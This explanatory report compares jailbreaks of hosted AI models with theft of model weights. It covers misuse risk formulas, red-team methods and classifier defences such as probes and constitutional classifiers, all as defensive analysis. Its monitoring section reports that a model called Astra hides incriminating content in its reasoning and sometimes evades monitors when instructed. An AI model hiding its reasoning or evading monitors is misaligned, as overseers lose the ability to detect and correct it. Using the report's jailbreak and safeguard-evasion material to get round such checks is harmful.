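# Jailbreaking and weight theft: how malicious actors could reach restricted AI capabilities, and how access can be limited

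## What are the two routes to a restricted capability, and how do they differ?

Some AI models can do things that their developers withhold from most users because of the harm they could enable, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. These abilities are called restricted capabilities. Malicious actors have two main routes to them. They can jailbreak the model, which means using it through the company that runs it, as any customer does, and finding prompts that get past its protections. Or they can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and run it on their own machines, where the company cannot watch or stop them. A company can be very good at blocking one route and poor at blocking the other.

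### Weights, hosted models and withheld capabilities

The weights of a large model are tens of billions of numbers or more, which a developer's computers adjust during training to improve the model's output. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model. They can also change it by fine-tuning, which adjusts the same numbers through further training on new data.

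Most people who use a leading model never have access to its weights. They use a hosted model, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and runs the model there. A user types into a chat window, or a program sends a request through an API (an interface that lets one piece of software use another), and the servers send back only the answer. Because every request and answer passes through its servers, the developer can screen and record them.

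For example, on 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released one underlying model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called safety classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user receives a notice. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gave the same account and added that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that reach it. Both products cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), so access to Mythos 5 depends on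 Anthropic's approval rather than on paying more. Because both products run on the same model, a thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would in effect have Mythos 5 without that approval.

Whether a capability is worth withholding depends on uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with the model than with the tools and information already available. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found provides no uplift. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines for developers from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, calls the same comparison marginal risk.

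Anthropic's case for uplift is most direct in cybersecurity. Models of this class are good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities and can carry out several stages of an attack in sequence, which makes attacks easier and cheaper. The evidence for biology is less direct. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Its models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, but Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result does not demonstrate an ability to design weapons.

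A developer could instead try to build a model that lacks the dangerous ability. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two ways to attempt this: filtering the training data, and "unlearning", which means removing specific knowledge after training. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, since vaccine researchers use knowledge of pathogens and the people who defend systems use knowledge of attacks. Unlearning may be reversible with fairly modest effort. Developers therefore rely more on measures that they apply once a model is in use. The capability stays in the weights while the restrictions are largely outside them, which makes the weights worth stealing.

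### Jailbreaks and weight theft

Here, a safeguard is any measure that stops a hosted model from giving harmful help. Examples include classifiers, monitoring of how customers use the service, and refusal training, which trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards.

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defines a universal jailbreak as a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. A narrow jailbreak obtains some information in specific circumstances. It is less useful to an attacker whose project has many steps, because it may work on one request and fail on the next, and each new attempt gives the company another chance to notice.

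In weight theft, the attacker copies the model's weights from the systems that hold them, which security specialists call exfiltration, either by breaking in from outside or with help from an insider. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes the two routes by the access the actor started with. It classes jailbreaking as "unauthorized use" because the company gave the person technical access, which the person then used for a forbidden purpose. Breaking in to take the weights is "unauthorized access", since the intruder was never granted any. An employee whose job already involves the weights is harder to classify. The Institute deals with such insiders under unauthorized access, and it asks developers to consider both employees who act alone and those who work with an outside attacker.

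An attacker can also get a restricted capability by taking over the account of a customer who already has access, or by training a new model on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that those developers then have very little power to roll back the release or prevent further sharing and modification.

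### How the routes compare

| | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | An account and a prompting technique that works | A way into the developer's systems or an insider's help, then the hardware and skill to run the model |
| Can the developer observe the use? | Yes, in principle, because every request crosses its servers | No, once the copy has left |
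| Can the developer revoke access? | Yes: it can close accounts, repair the weakness or switch the model off | No |
| Do safeguards remain? | Yes, though the attacker gets around them for some requests | Classifiers and monitoring stay behind; refusal training comes with the weights, but the holder can try to train it away |
| What does running the model cost? | The customer price ($10 and $50 per million tokens for Fable 5) | The attacker's own hardware, power and staff |
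| Novice | The only realistic route of the two | Out of reach, unless someone else passes on a copy |
| Criminal group | Suits most groups | Possible for the most skilled |
| Insider | Adds little to the access they have | Suits those who already work near the weights |
| State | Possible, but leaves a record with the company | Suits states with strong intrusion skills and hardware |

The rows on actors are judgements based on what each route requires, and nobody has measured them. They also describe who could carry out the attack, but someone else may end up with the capability. For example, if a state or criminal group stole a model's weights and published them, a novice could download them.

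A company that can observe every request may still fail to recognise a harmful one, and a successful jailbreak has by definition got past at least some of the safeguards. But a company that hosts the model can keep the requests and examine them again later, which it can't do when someone else runs stolen weights. Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or higher capability, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

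A company can revoke access to a hosted model for every customer at once, as Anthropic later did with both products to comply with a US government directive. Revocation can't take back the answers a jailbreaker has already received, so its value depends on how quickly the company notices the jailbreak. Cutting off access after two days could stop an attack that needs weeks of help from the model, but it would be too late to stop one that needs a single answer.

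A thief can fine-tune stolen weights without the developer's permission, which may weaken the safeguards that come with them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that fine-tuning can reduce how often a model refuses dangerous requests, so it asks developers to think carefully before offering fine-tuning even to customers of a hosted model.

### Deployment safeguards and weight security

Developers use separate measures against the two routes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. All twelve include deployment mitigations, which are measures to keep people from using a model's dangerous capabilities without authorisation. All except the policy of Naver, a South Korean internet company, also include weight security, which is information security to keep unauthorised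 people from getting the weights.

The measures against jailbreaking and weight theft have little in common. Anthropic (2026) keeps two lists of plans from October 2024 on its policy page, one for deployment and one for security. The deployment list has four layers: access controls that fit the safeguards to the user, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower classifiers that study the answers afterwards, and a procedure for spotting and repairing new jailbreaks. The security list includes a rule that several people must authorise access to the weights, tighter control over what software may run on staff computers, and decoy files of fake weights to expose intruders. The same division appears in the professional literature, where the Frontier Model Forum's report covers measures on models and the systems around them but excludes organisational security.

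Deployment mitigations depend on weight security more than weight security depends on them. Once someone steals the weights, the developer's classifiers no longer constrain whoever holds the copy, whereas jailbreaking a hosted model does not give the attacker its weights. METR points out that deployment mitigations work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. Magic, which builds coding models, acknowledges this in its policy and cites it as a reason to put particular emphasis on information security. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, defines its levels of deployment protection on the assumption that nobody has breached its development environment.

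A single finding about a model's capabilities often triggers both misuse safeguards and security controls. Under an older version of Anthropic's policy, which the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological or similar weapons had to meet one standard for deployment and another for security. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's second version, reports that a "High" rating in biology or chemistry always brings security controls, but brings misuse safeguards only when OpenAI deploys the model externally. This makes sense because thieves can steal a model before the public has access to it and can try to jailbreak it. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around a model called Astra while still developing it.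 The measures included isolated testing environments and stronger protection and encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Companies also claim to protect their models against only some kinds of thieves. According to the policies METR quotes, Microsoft aims to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, and xAI aims to protect against a "motivated non-state actor". The version of Anthropic's standard that METR compared covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, along with state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. An amendment in May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Google DeepMind bases its recommendations on a scale of security levels from RAND, a US research organisation. It recommends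 level 2 for its first thresholds in biological and cyber misuse, but level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Under these policies, a model that gives serious help with weapons does not automatically receive protection against the most capable states.

METR's list of updates dates this edition of its comparison to 9 December 2025, and some of the policies have changed since. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a substantial rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, and by May the policy had reached version 3.3. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was also preparing another version of its framework.

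Government guidance follows the same split. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines set seven objectives. The third is to protect the model from unauthorized access, and the fifth and sixth are to mitigate misuse before deployment and monitor for it afterwards. The third applies only "if necessary", since only some models warrant careful storage. For those that do, the Institute advises developers who rely on keeping the model confidential to build it only once the risk of unauthorized access is sufficiently low, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rises. NIST, the standards agency that housed the Institute, presents the guidelines as voluntary, and they remain a draft. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the consultation as closed in March 2025 and the text as still in processing.

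METR compares the company policies with two other instruments that go further than advice. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to safety mitigations that withstand jailbreaking and, in a separate commitment, to cybersecurity against model theft. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they reduce catastrophic risks and, separately, how they secure their weights. The requirement on securing weights covers only unreleased ones, because anyone can already download weights that have been published.

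## How do misuse risk models turn difficulty of access into an estimate of harm?

A developer defending against both jailbreaking and weight theft needs to know how much harm each extra obstacle prevents. Suppose a new classifier raises the time it takes to jailbreak a model from three days to three weeks. That increase measures effort, so the developer can't tell from it alone how many attacks the classifier prevents. Misuse risk models are meant to help estimate this. They break harm into a chain of quantities, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, and then calculate how the total changes when access gets harder.

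*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's strategy for making it "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors to reach a model's dangerous capabilities. The strategy combines safeguards on the hosted model with security for the weights. Both are costly and can get in the way of beneficial uses, so the developer first tests whether the model has a dangerous capability. If it does, a red team (people who attack the system on the developer's behalf) tries to get around the protections. Shah and colleagues would give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the red team. But they concede that red teaming currently measures only how hard a capability is to reach, and that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

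### The uplift model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes one way to turn difficulty of access into an estimate of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. This one concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant would give real help with a large-scale attack if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the harm the assistant adds stays below some threshold. The central calculation in the argument is what the paper calls an uplift model.

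It covers only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A project counts as an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. Experts on the threat then estimate two things about these attempts:

- The **time-cost curve** gives the chance that an attempt succeeds for each amount of time the novice puts in.
- The **willingness-to-pay distribution** describes how much time novices will put in before they stop. The payment here is in time rather than money.

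Both matter, since a project that takes a year is not much of a danger if nearly everyone gives up after a month. To get the risk, the developer weights the chance of success at each duration by the share of attempts that last that long, adds up the results, and multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage from each success:

risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *p(t)* is the time-cost curve and *f(t)* is the willingness-to-pay distribution.

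The developer does this calculation three times and changes only the time-cost curve. The starting point is a world without the assistant, in which novices rely on whatever tools already exist. Next comes the assistant with no safeguards, which lets a novice reach the same chance of success sooner. Tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities inform this curve. The last calculation is for the assistant with its safeguards on, and the uplift is this final risk minus the risk in the world without the assistant. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the curve for the unprotected assistant. This looks like a slip, since the definitions include a separate curve for that case.)

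The curve for the protected assistant comes from the red team. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that stands for the help a real project would need. Each red teamer tries to get these requests answered, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant). This gives a record for each red teamer of how many requests they got answered against how long they spent evading safeguards. The developer pools these records and extrapolates them into a smooth trend. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day on an unprotected assistant, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra time *E(r)*, then:

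p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In other words, a novice who has had *r* requests answered is exactly as likely to succeed as before, but gets there later.

For example, with invented numbers, suppose a novice makes five requests a day and has a 4% chance of success after 100 answers. Getting those answers takes 20 days without safeguards, or 60 days if the safeguards add 40 days of jailbreaking. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only one in ten would persist for 60, the safeguards cut the number who get all 100 answers by four fifths. Those who do persist still have a 4% chance of success. The same 40-day delay would deter a much smaller share of a more patient group.

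Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and say that some are false, although a developer can choose inputs that err towards overstating the risk. For instance, they assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. They also assume a fixed number of attempts per year. This seems the most doubtful assumption, because an assistant that makes an attack feasible might attract people who would not otherwise try.

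### Bans, new jailbreaks and stolen weights

Account bans are awkward to test alongside other safeguards because red teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore let the red team continue, tell its members when the system would have banned them, and add a time penalty to their score. A separate red team tries to get new accounts past the company's identity checks, and its results determine the size of the penalty. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that no red team can try.

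The hypothetical developer also repairs weaknesses as it finds them. It retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, pays people who report them, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It continues red teaming after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to reduce it by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

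The one-month response time is arbitrary, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge, but they check whether it would be fast enough. They simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. Novices partway through an attempt keep their progress and then advance at the rate they would without safeguards. In the example they plot, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response is fast enough. They don't address faster attacks, which could finish within the month, and leave them to future work. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak's release doesn't prompt additional attempts.

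The calculation does not include weight theft. The closest the safety case comes to covering it is the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, partly because nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That assumption may be reasonable for novices acting alone, but if someone else stole the weights and published them, neither the time penalties nor the one-month response would apply.

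### A formula with both routes

Most other quantitative models leave out access. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The researchers estimate these quantities without AI and then with it, using an AI system's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks to judge how much it would help. In seven of the nine models, the best AI available at the time raised the expected losses. These estimates assume that attackers have "unrestricted access" to the AI, so the models have no parameter for the effect of a safeguard.

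However, their method does include a rule for steps that an attacker can complete in either of two ways, and the same rule works for access. Together with the factors above, it gives a general formula:

expected added harm = the sum, over all groups of actors, of N × q × A × S × D

where A = J + W − J × W

*N* is the number of actors in the group, and *q* is the chance that each one makes an attempt in a given year. *A* is the chance that an actor who tries gets access by any route. It combines *J*, the chance of getting access through a jailbreak, and *W*, the chance through a copy of the weights. Subtracting J × W avoids double-counting actors who manage both. *S* is how much access raises an actor's chance of success above what it would be otherwise, including with an open-weight model. *D* is the damage from a success.

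Refusal training, classifiers and monitoring lower *J*, and securing the weights lowers *W*. Some measures that Shah and colleagues discuss work whichever route the attacker takes. If a developer could reliably remove a dangerous capability from the model, *S* would fall for every attacker. Using AI to patch critical infrastructure quickly would also lower *S* or *D* for every attacker.

The access term *A* can never be smaller than the larger of *J* and *W*. This matters a lot for where a developer should spend its effort, because once jailbreaking is much less likely to work than theft, making jailbreaking even harder barely reduces *A*.

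### A worked example

The numbers below are all invented. They describe 1,000 novices who might want to carry out an attack and one hostile state.

| Input | Novices | State |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors (N) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance of an attempt in a year (q) | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of access by jailbreak (J) | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of access through the weights (W) | 0.1% | 40% |
| Added chance of success with access (S) | 2% | 10% |
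| Damage from a success (D) | $1 billion | $4 billion |

For the novices, multiplying all the inputs except the chance of access gives $200 million a year (1,000 × 1% × 2% × $1 billion). The state's total is also $200 million, so the two groups are easy to compare. The novices have a 20.08% chance of access, which makes their expected harm about $40 million a year. The state has a 58% chance, which makes its expected harm $116 million. The next table shows how these estimates change when the developer improves one defence or both.

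| Change to the defences | Novices ($ million) | State ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 116.0 | 156.2 |
| Jailbreak chance cut to a tenth | 4.2 | 83.6 | 87.8 |
| Jailbreak chance cut to a hundredth | 0.6 | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| Weights chance cut to a tenth | 40.0 | 65.6 | 105.6 |
| Both cut to a tenth | 4.0 | 13.8 | 17.8 |

The first tenfold improvement against jailbreaks removes about $68 million of expected harm per year. A second removes only $7 million, because almost all of the remaining harm comes from a state that can steal the weights. Improving weight security instead of making that second improvement would have removed $70 million. But a developer that worked only on weight security would not noticeably reduce the harm from novices, who hardly ever get hold of weights in this example.

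The advice to turn to weight security depends heavily on the state's row, though. Suppose a successful attack by the state would do $40 million of damage rather than $4 billion, perhaps because the state mostly wants to spy. After the first improvement against jailbreaks, the total would be about $5 million. A second improvement against jailbreaks would cut it to $1.4 million, whereas better weight security would cut it only to $4.2 million. Preventing jailbreaks would then take priority over weight security, even though both routes are as difficult as before.

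Such models may therefore still have a limited use when their inputs are poor. Within one group of actors, *N*, *q*, *S* and *D* multiply the harm estimates for both routes equally, so a developer can compare the routes without knowing any of these values, provided that access by either route is worth the same to the attacker. But choosing between a defence that mostly stops novices and one that mostly stops states requires estimates of all four.

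### How good are the inputs?

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to estimate these other factors for individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He divides people into three groups: biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else with sufficient resources. For each group, he estimates how many people there are, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share could also carry out the rest of the plan, and how many would try in a given year. He adds the results for the three groups, then multiplies by the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic and by the likely number of deaths.

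He compares the present with a future in which AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps people plan attacks. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000, the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The higher figures are for AI without any mitigations, which is equivalent to setting the access term to 1. If safeguards and security left only one in ten would-be attackers with access, the formula above would reduce the 12,000 added deaths a year to about 1,200.

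But Righetti's 90% range for the 14,000 deaths runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and multiplying by an access term does not narrow it. He considers the evidence weakest on how many people would want to carry out such an attack and on whether known viruses could cause an epidemic. Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates and gave a lower median of 8,000 deaths. But they had first read a draft of his reasoning, which Righetti notes could have anchored them.

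His results also show why it matters that the uplift model fixes the number of attempts. When he raises only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only their willingness to try, to one in a million, they stay below 33,000. When he raises both, they exceed 100,000. If a more capable AI system also makes attacks more attractive, a calculation that holds the number of attempts constant could understate the risk by a large factor.

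It is unclear how well experts can estimate these numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues later found the opposite error when they asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with access to AI would complete the three core tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%, compared with 6.6% for novices who had only the internet, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically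 significant.

So forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. The second error matters more for a risk model, because *S* is about what people achieve with the help they get. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't establish how much later models help. Forecasters who answered again after seeing the results lowered their median estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

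The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 46 experts how much mitigations would help. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With AI at that level, the estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their weights unpublished and protected their models against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders. This is some evidence that experts think restricting access would reduce the risk. But the 0.4% estimate covers all of these measures together, so the effect of jailbreak protection can't be separated from the rest. Keeping weights unpublished also doesn't prevent someone from stealing them.

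The cyber estimates have a similar problem. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they assessed just one of the study's nine scenarios. For the other eight, the estimates came from a language model simulating five experts. On the scenario that both assessed, the human experts predicted much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. In two scenarios, the model's estimates showed AI reducing the risk, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to the narrow ranges the model gave. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but hope that publishing them will help experts identify where they disagree.

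An older objection is that there is too little evidence to put into any risk model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)* reviewed the research on AI and biological threats and found it early-stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. To address the general lack of evidence, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call on developers to measure uplift directly in people using an AI model, rather than rely on benchmarks and red teaming. That would improve the estimate of *S*, but it would not show how many people want to attack.

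Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also recognise a danger in the usual remedy of choosing a cautious value for every input. The model multiplies these values together, so the caution compounds, and a developer that chooses enough cautious values will get alarming results for systems that pose little risk.

### Red teamers and shared jailbreaks

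The estimate of how long a jailbreak takes comes from red teamers the developer recruits, who may be more or less skilled than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team stronger than the novices it represents. They would hire people with proven skill at evading safeguards, pay bonuses for success, drop poor performers, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company, since they might want the system to pass. Red teamers can also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

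These choices make sense if the attackers are novices working alone. They give much less assurance about a state, which can assign a team of specialists to the job for months. Time is also a poor measure of the obstacle for a state, which may have little trouble putting in 40 extra days of work that would make most novices give up.

A harder problem is that attackers can share jailbreaks. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each person searching for a universal jailbreak has a 1% chance of finding one in a given month. A red team of 20 would have an 18% chance of finding at least one that month. If 1,000 people searched after the model's release, at least one would almost certainly succeed and could post the method online. The time a typical red teamer needs would then be a poor guide to the time a typical attacker needs.

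Clymer and colleagues are aware of this, so they let the red team search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks once the system is in use. That should work for jailbreaks that circulate widely, but it works less well for one that a small group keeps to itself, because the developer can't begin its one-month response until it notices the jailbreak.

Sharing can also concentrate the harm in rare years. In the worked example, a 2% chance of access by jailbreak could mean that one novice in 50 gets through each year, or that a universal jailbreak circulates in one year out of 50 and all of them get through. The expected harm is about $4 million a year in both cases. But in the second case there is almost no harm in most years and an expected $200 million in the bad one, so a developer would gain far more from being able to shut off access quickly.

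### When the routes are not independent

The formula for *A* assumes that success by one route doesn't change the chance of success by the other. This is unlikely to be true of real attackers. A state that can steal weights probably also has people who are good at jailbreaking, in which case both routes would succeed together more often than the formula allows, and the total chance of access would be lower. With the state's original inputs, *A* could be anywhere from 40%, if jailbreaking worked only when theft would also have worked, to 70%, if the two routes never both worked. The expected harm would range from $80 million to $140 million, compared with $116 million under independence, which is a modest error next to the uncertainty in the other inputs.

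A link between groups of actors can matter much more. The novices in the example have a 0.1% chance of getting the weights because they can't steal them. If the state stole and published the weights, and half of the novices managed to run a copy, their chance of access would be at least 50%. Even with the strongest jailbreak protection in the table, the expected harm from novices would rise from $0.6 million to about $100 million a year.

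## How do the safeguards on a hosted model work, and why can they still fail?

The chance of getting access through a jailbreak, *J* in the formula above, depends on several safeguards that act at different times. Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for help making a banned chemical. The developer can stop the request when it arrives or while the model is working on an answer. Someone can also review the conversation afterwards, though that is too late to stop that answer. Each safeguard uses different information, so each can miss different things.

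### The path of a single request

Developers train part of the defence into the model before customers use it. In refusal training, the developer shows the model thousands of requests it should decline, and the model learns to recognise similar ones. The model can take the whole conversation into account, but it may miss a harmful request worded very differently from the training examples. A New York Times report, which The Indian Express reprinted in May 2026, described this training as only partly effective.

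Resistance to jailbreaks seems to be improving. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from how OpenAI builds such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that automated attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to defeat GPT models, so lower scores for earlier GPT models are expected.

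A separate input classifier also checks the request. Because it is a different model with a narrower job, wording that gets the main model to help won't necessarily get past the classifier. But it processes only the customer's side of the exchange, so it can miss a request that looks harmless until the main model has put its parts together.

While the model works on the request, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a very simple classifier that uses these numbers as its input:

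p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, *w* and *b* are values that the probe learns in training, and σ is a function that turns the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. A single odd token could set off a false alarm, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average the score over neighbouring tokens. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. On a mid-sized open-weight model, they estimate that the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In their tests, however, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests.

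Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning mainly to catch the model taking unauthorised actions, rather than to catch malicious customers. The written reasoning isn't a fully reliable record, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. That evasion is relevant to misuse because a jailbroken model is following an attacker's instructions.

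If the model starts to give a harmful answer, an output classifier can still interrupt it. The classifier scores the text as the model produces it and cuts off the answer when the score gets too high. This catches harmful content even when the request looked innocent, unless the model disguises the answer so that it only makes sense alongside the request.

The developer can also analyse stored conversations later, with slower and more thorough methods. This is the only layer that can easily compare a customer's requests over several weeks. OpenAI has a system that combines safety signals across conversations. It tested the system on self-harm and violence, where often no single message reveals the user's intent. Later analysis works only if the developer keeps records. Anthropic has a rule of keeping all traffic for 30 days, but it now makes an exception for its newest public model. According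 to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible business customers can use the model with no data retention until Anthropic has a new system ready that will store the data on infrastructure the customer controls.

Finally, the developer can act against the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations, which trained staff then assess in context. OpenAI may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Stopping them depends on identity checks that can recognise a returning user. According to the New York Times report, companies also have a huge amount of activity to track and are wary of barring legitimate users. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI can take the milder step of having Astra refuse a broader range of requests and having the monitoring systems take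 more context into account.

### Training classifiers from written rules

Much of the published evidence on classifiers comes from two papers by Anthropic researchers. To train a classifier, a developer needs many examples of both harmful and harmless conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated these examples from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is and isn't allowed. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

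A language model without refusal training writes requests and answers that cover every category in the constitution. The researchers then translate and paraphrase these examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them. Another model invents new attacks. The researchers train the classifiers on all of this material and on harmless conversations, which help limit false alarms. If they worry about a new kind of harm, they can edit the constitution and generate new data.

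Sharma and colleagues tested two main versions. They invited 405 people to attack one of them, a prototype, by trying to make it answer ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

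The second version covered chemical weapons and was much more practical. It refused only an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreak attempts from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4%. Human red teamers did not attack this version in the study, so the paper showed strong resistance to human attackers and a tolerable refusal rate only in separate systems. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that participants in a bug bounty for the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

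A weakness of this design is that one classifier reads only the request and the other reads only the answer. In the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer in the context of the request. This made disguised answers easier to recognise but cost 50% more, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheaper one can flag too many exchanges because those it flags go to the exchange classifier instead of being refused.

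In the final design, a probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. The next table compares this system with the earlier ones. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got more than five of eight weapons-related questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

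| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attack queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

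The fall in cost is large and easy to measure, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because it rests on so few discoveries. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 queries would have turned up about four serious weaknesses. If discoveries happen at random, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none even with no improvement. The test rounds also differed in their questions, their bounty payments and the models the classifiers protected.

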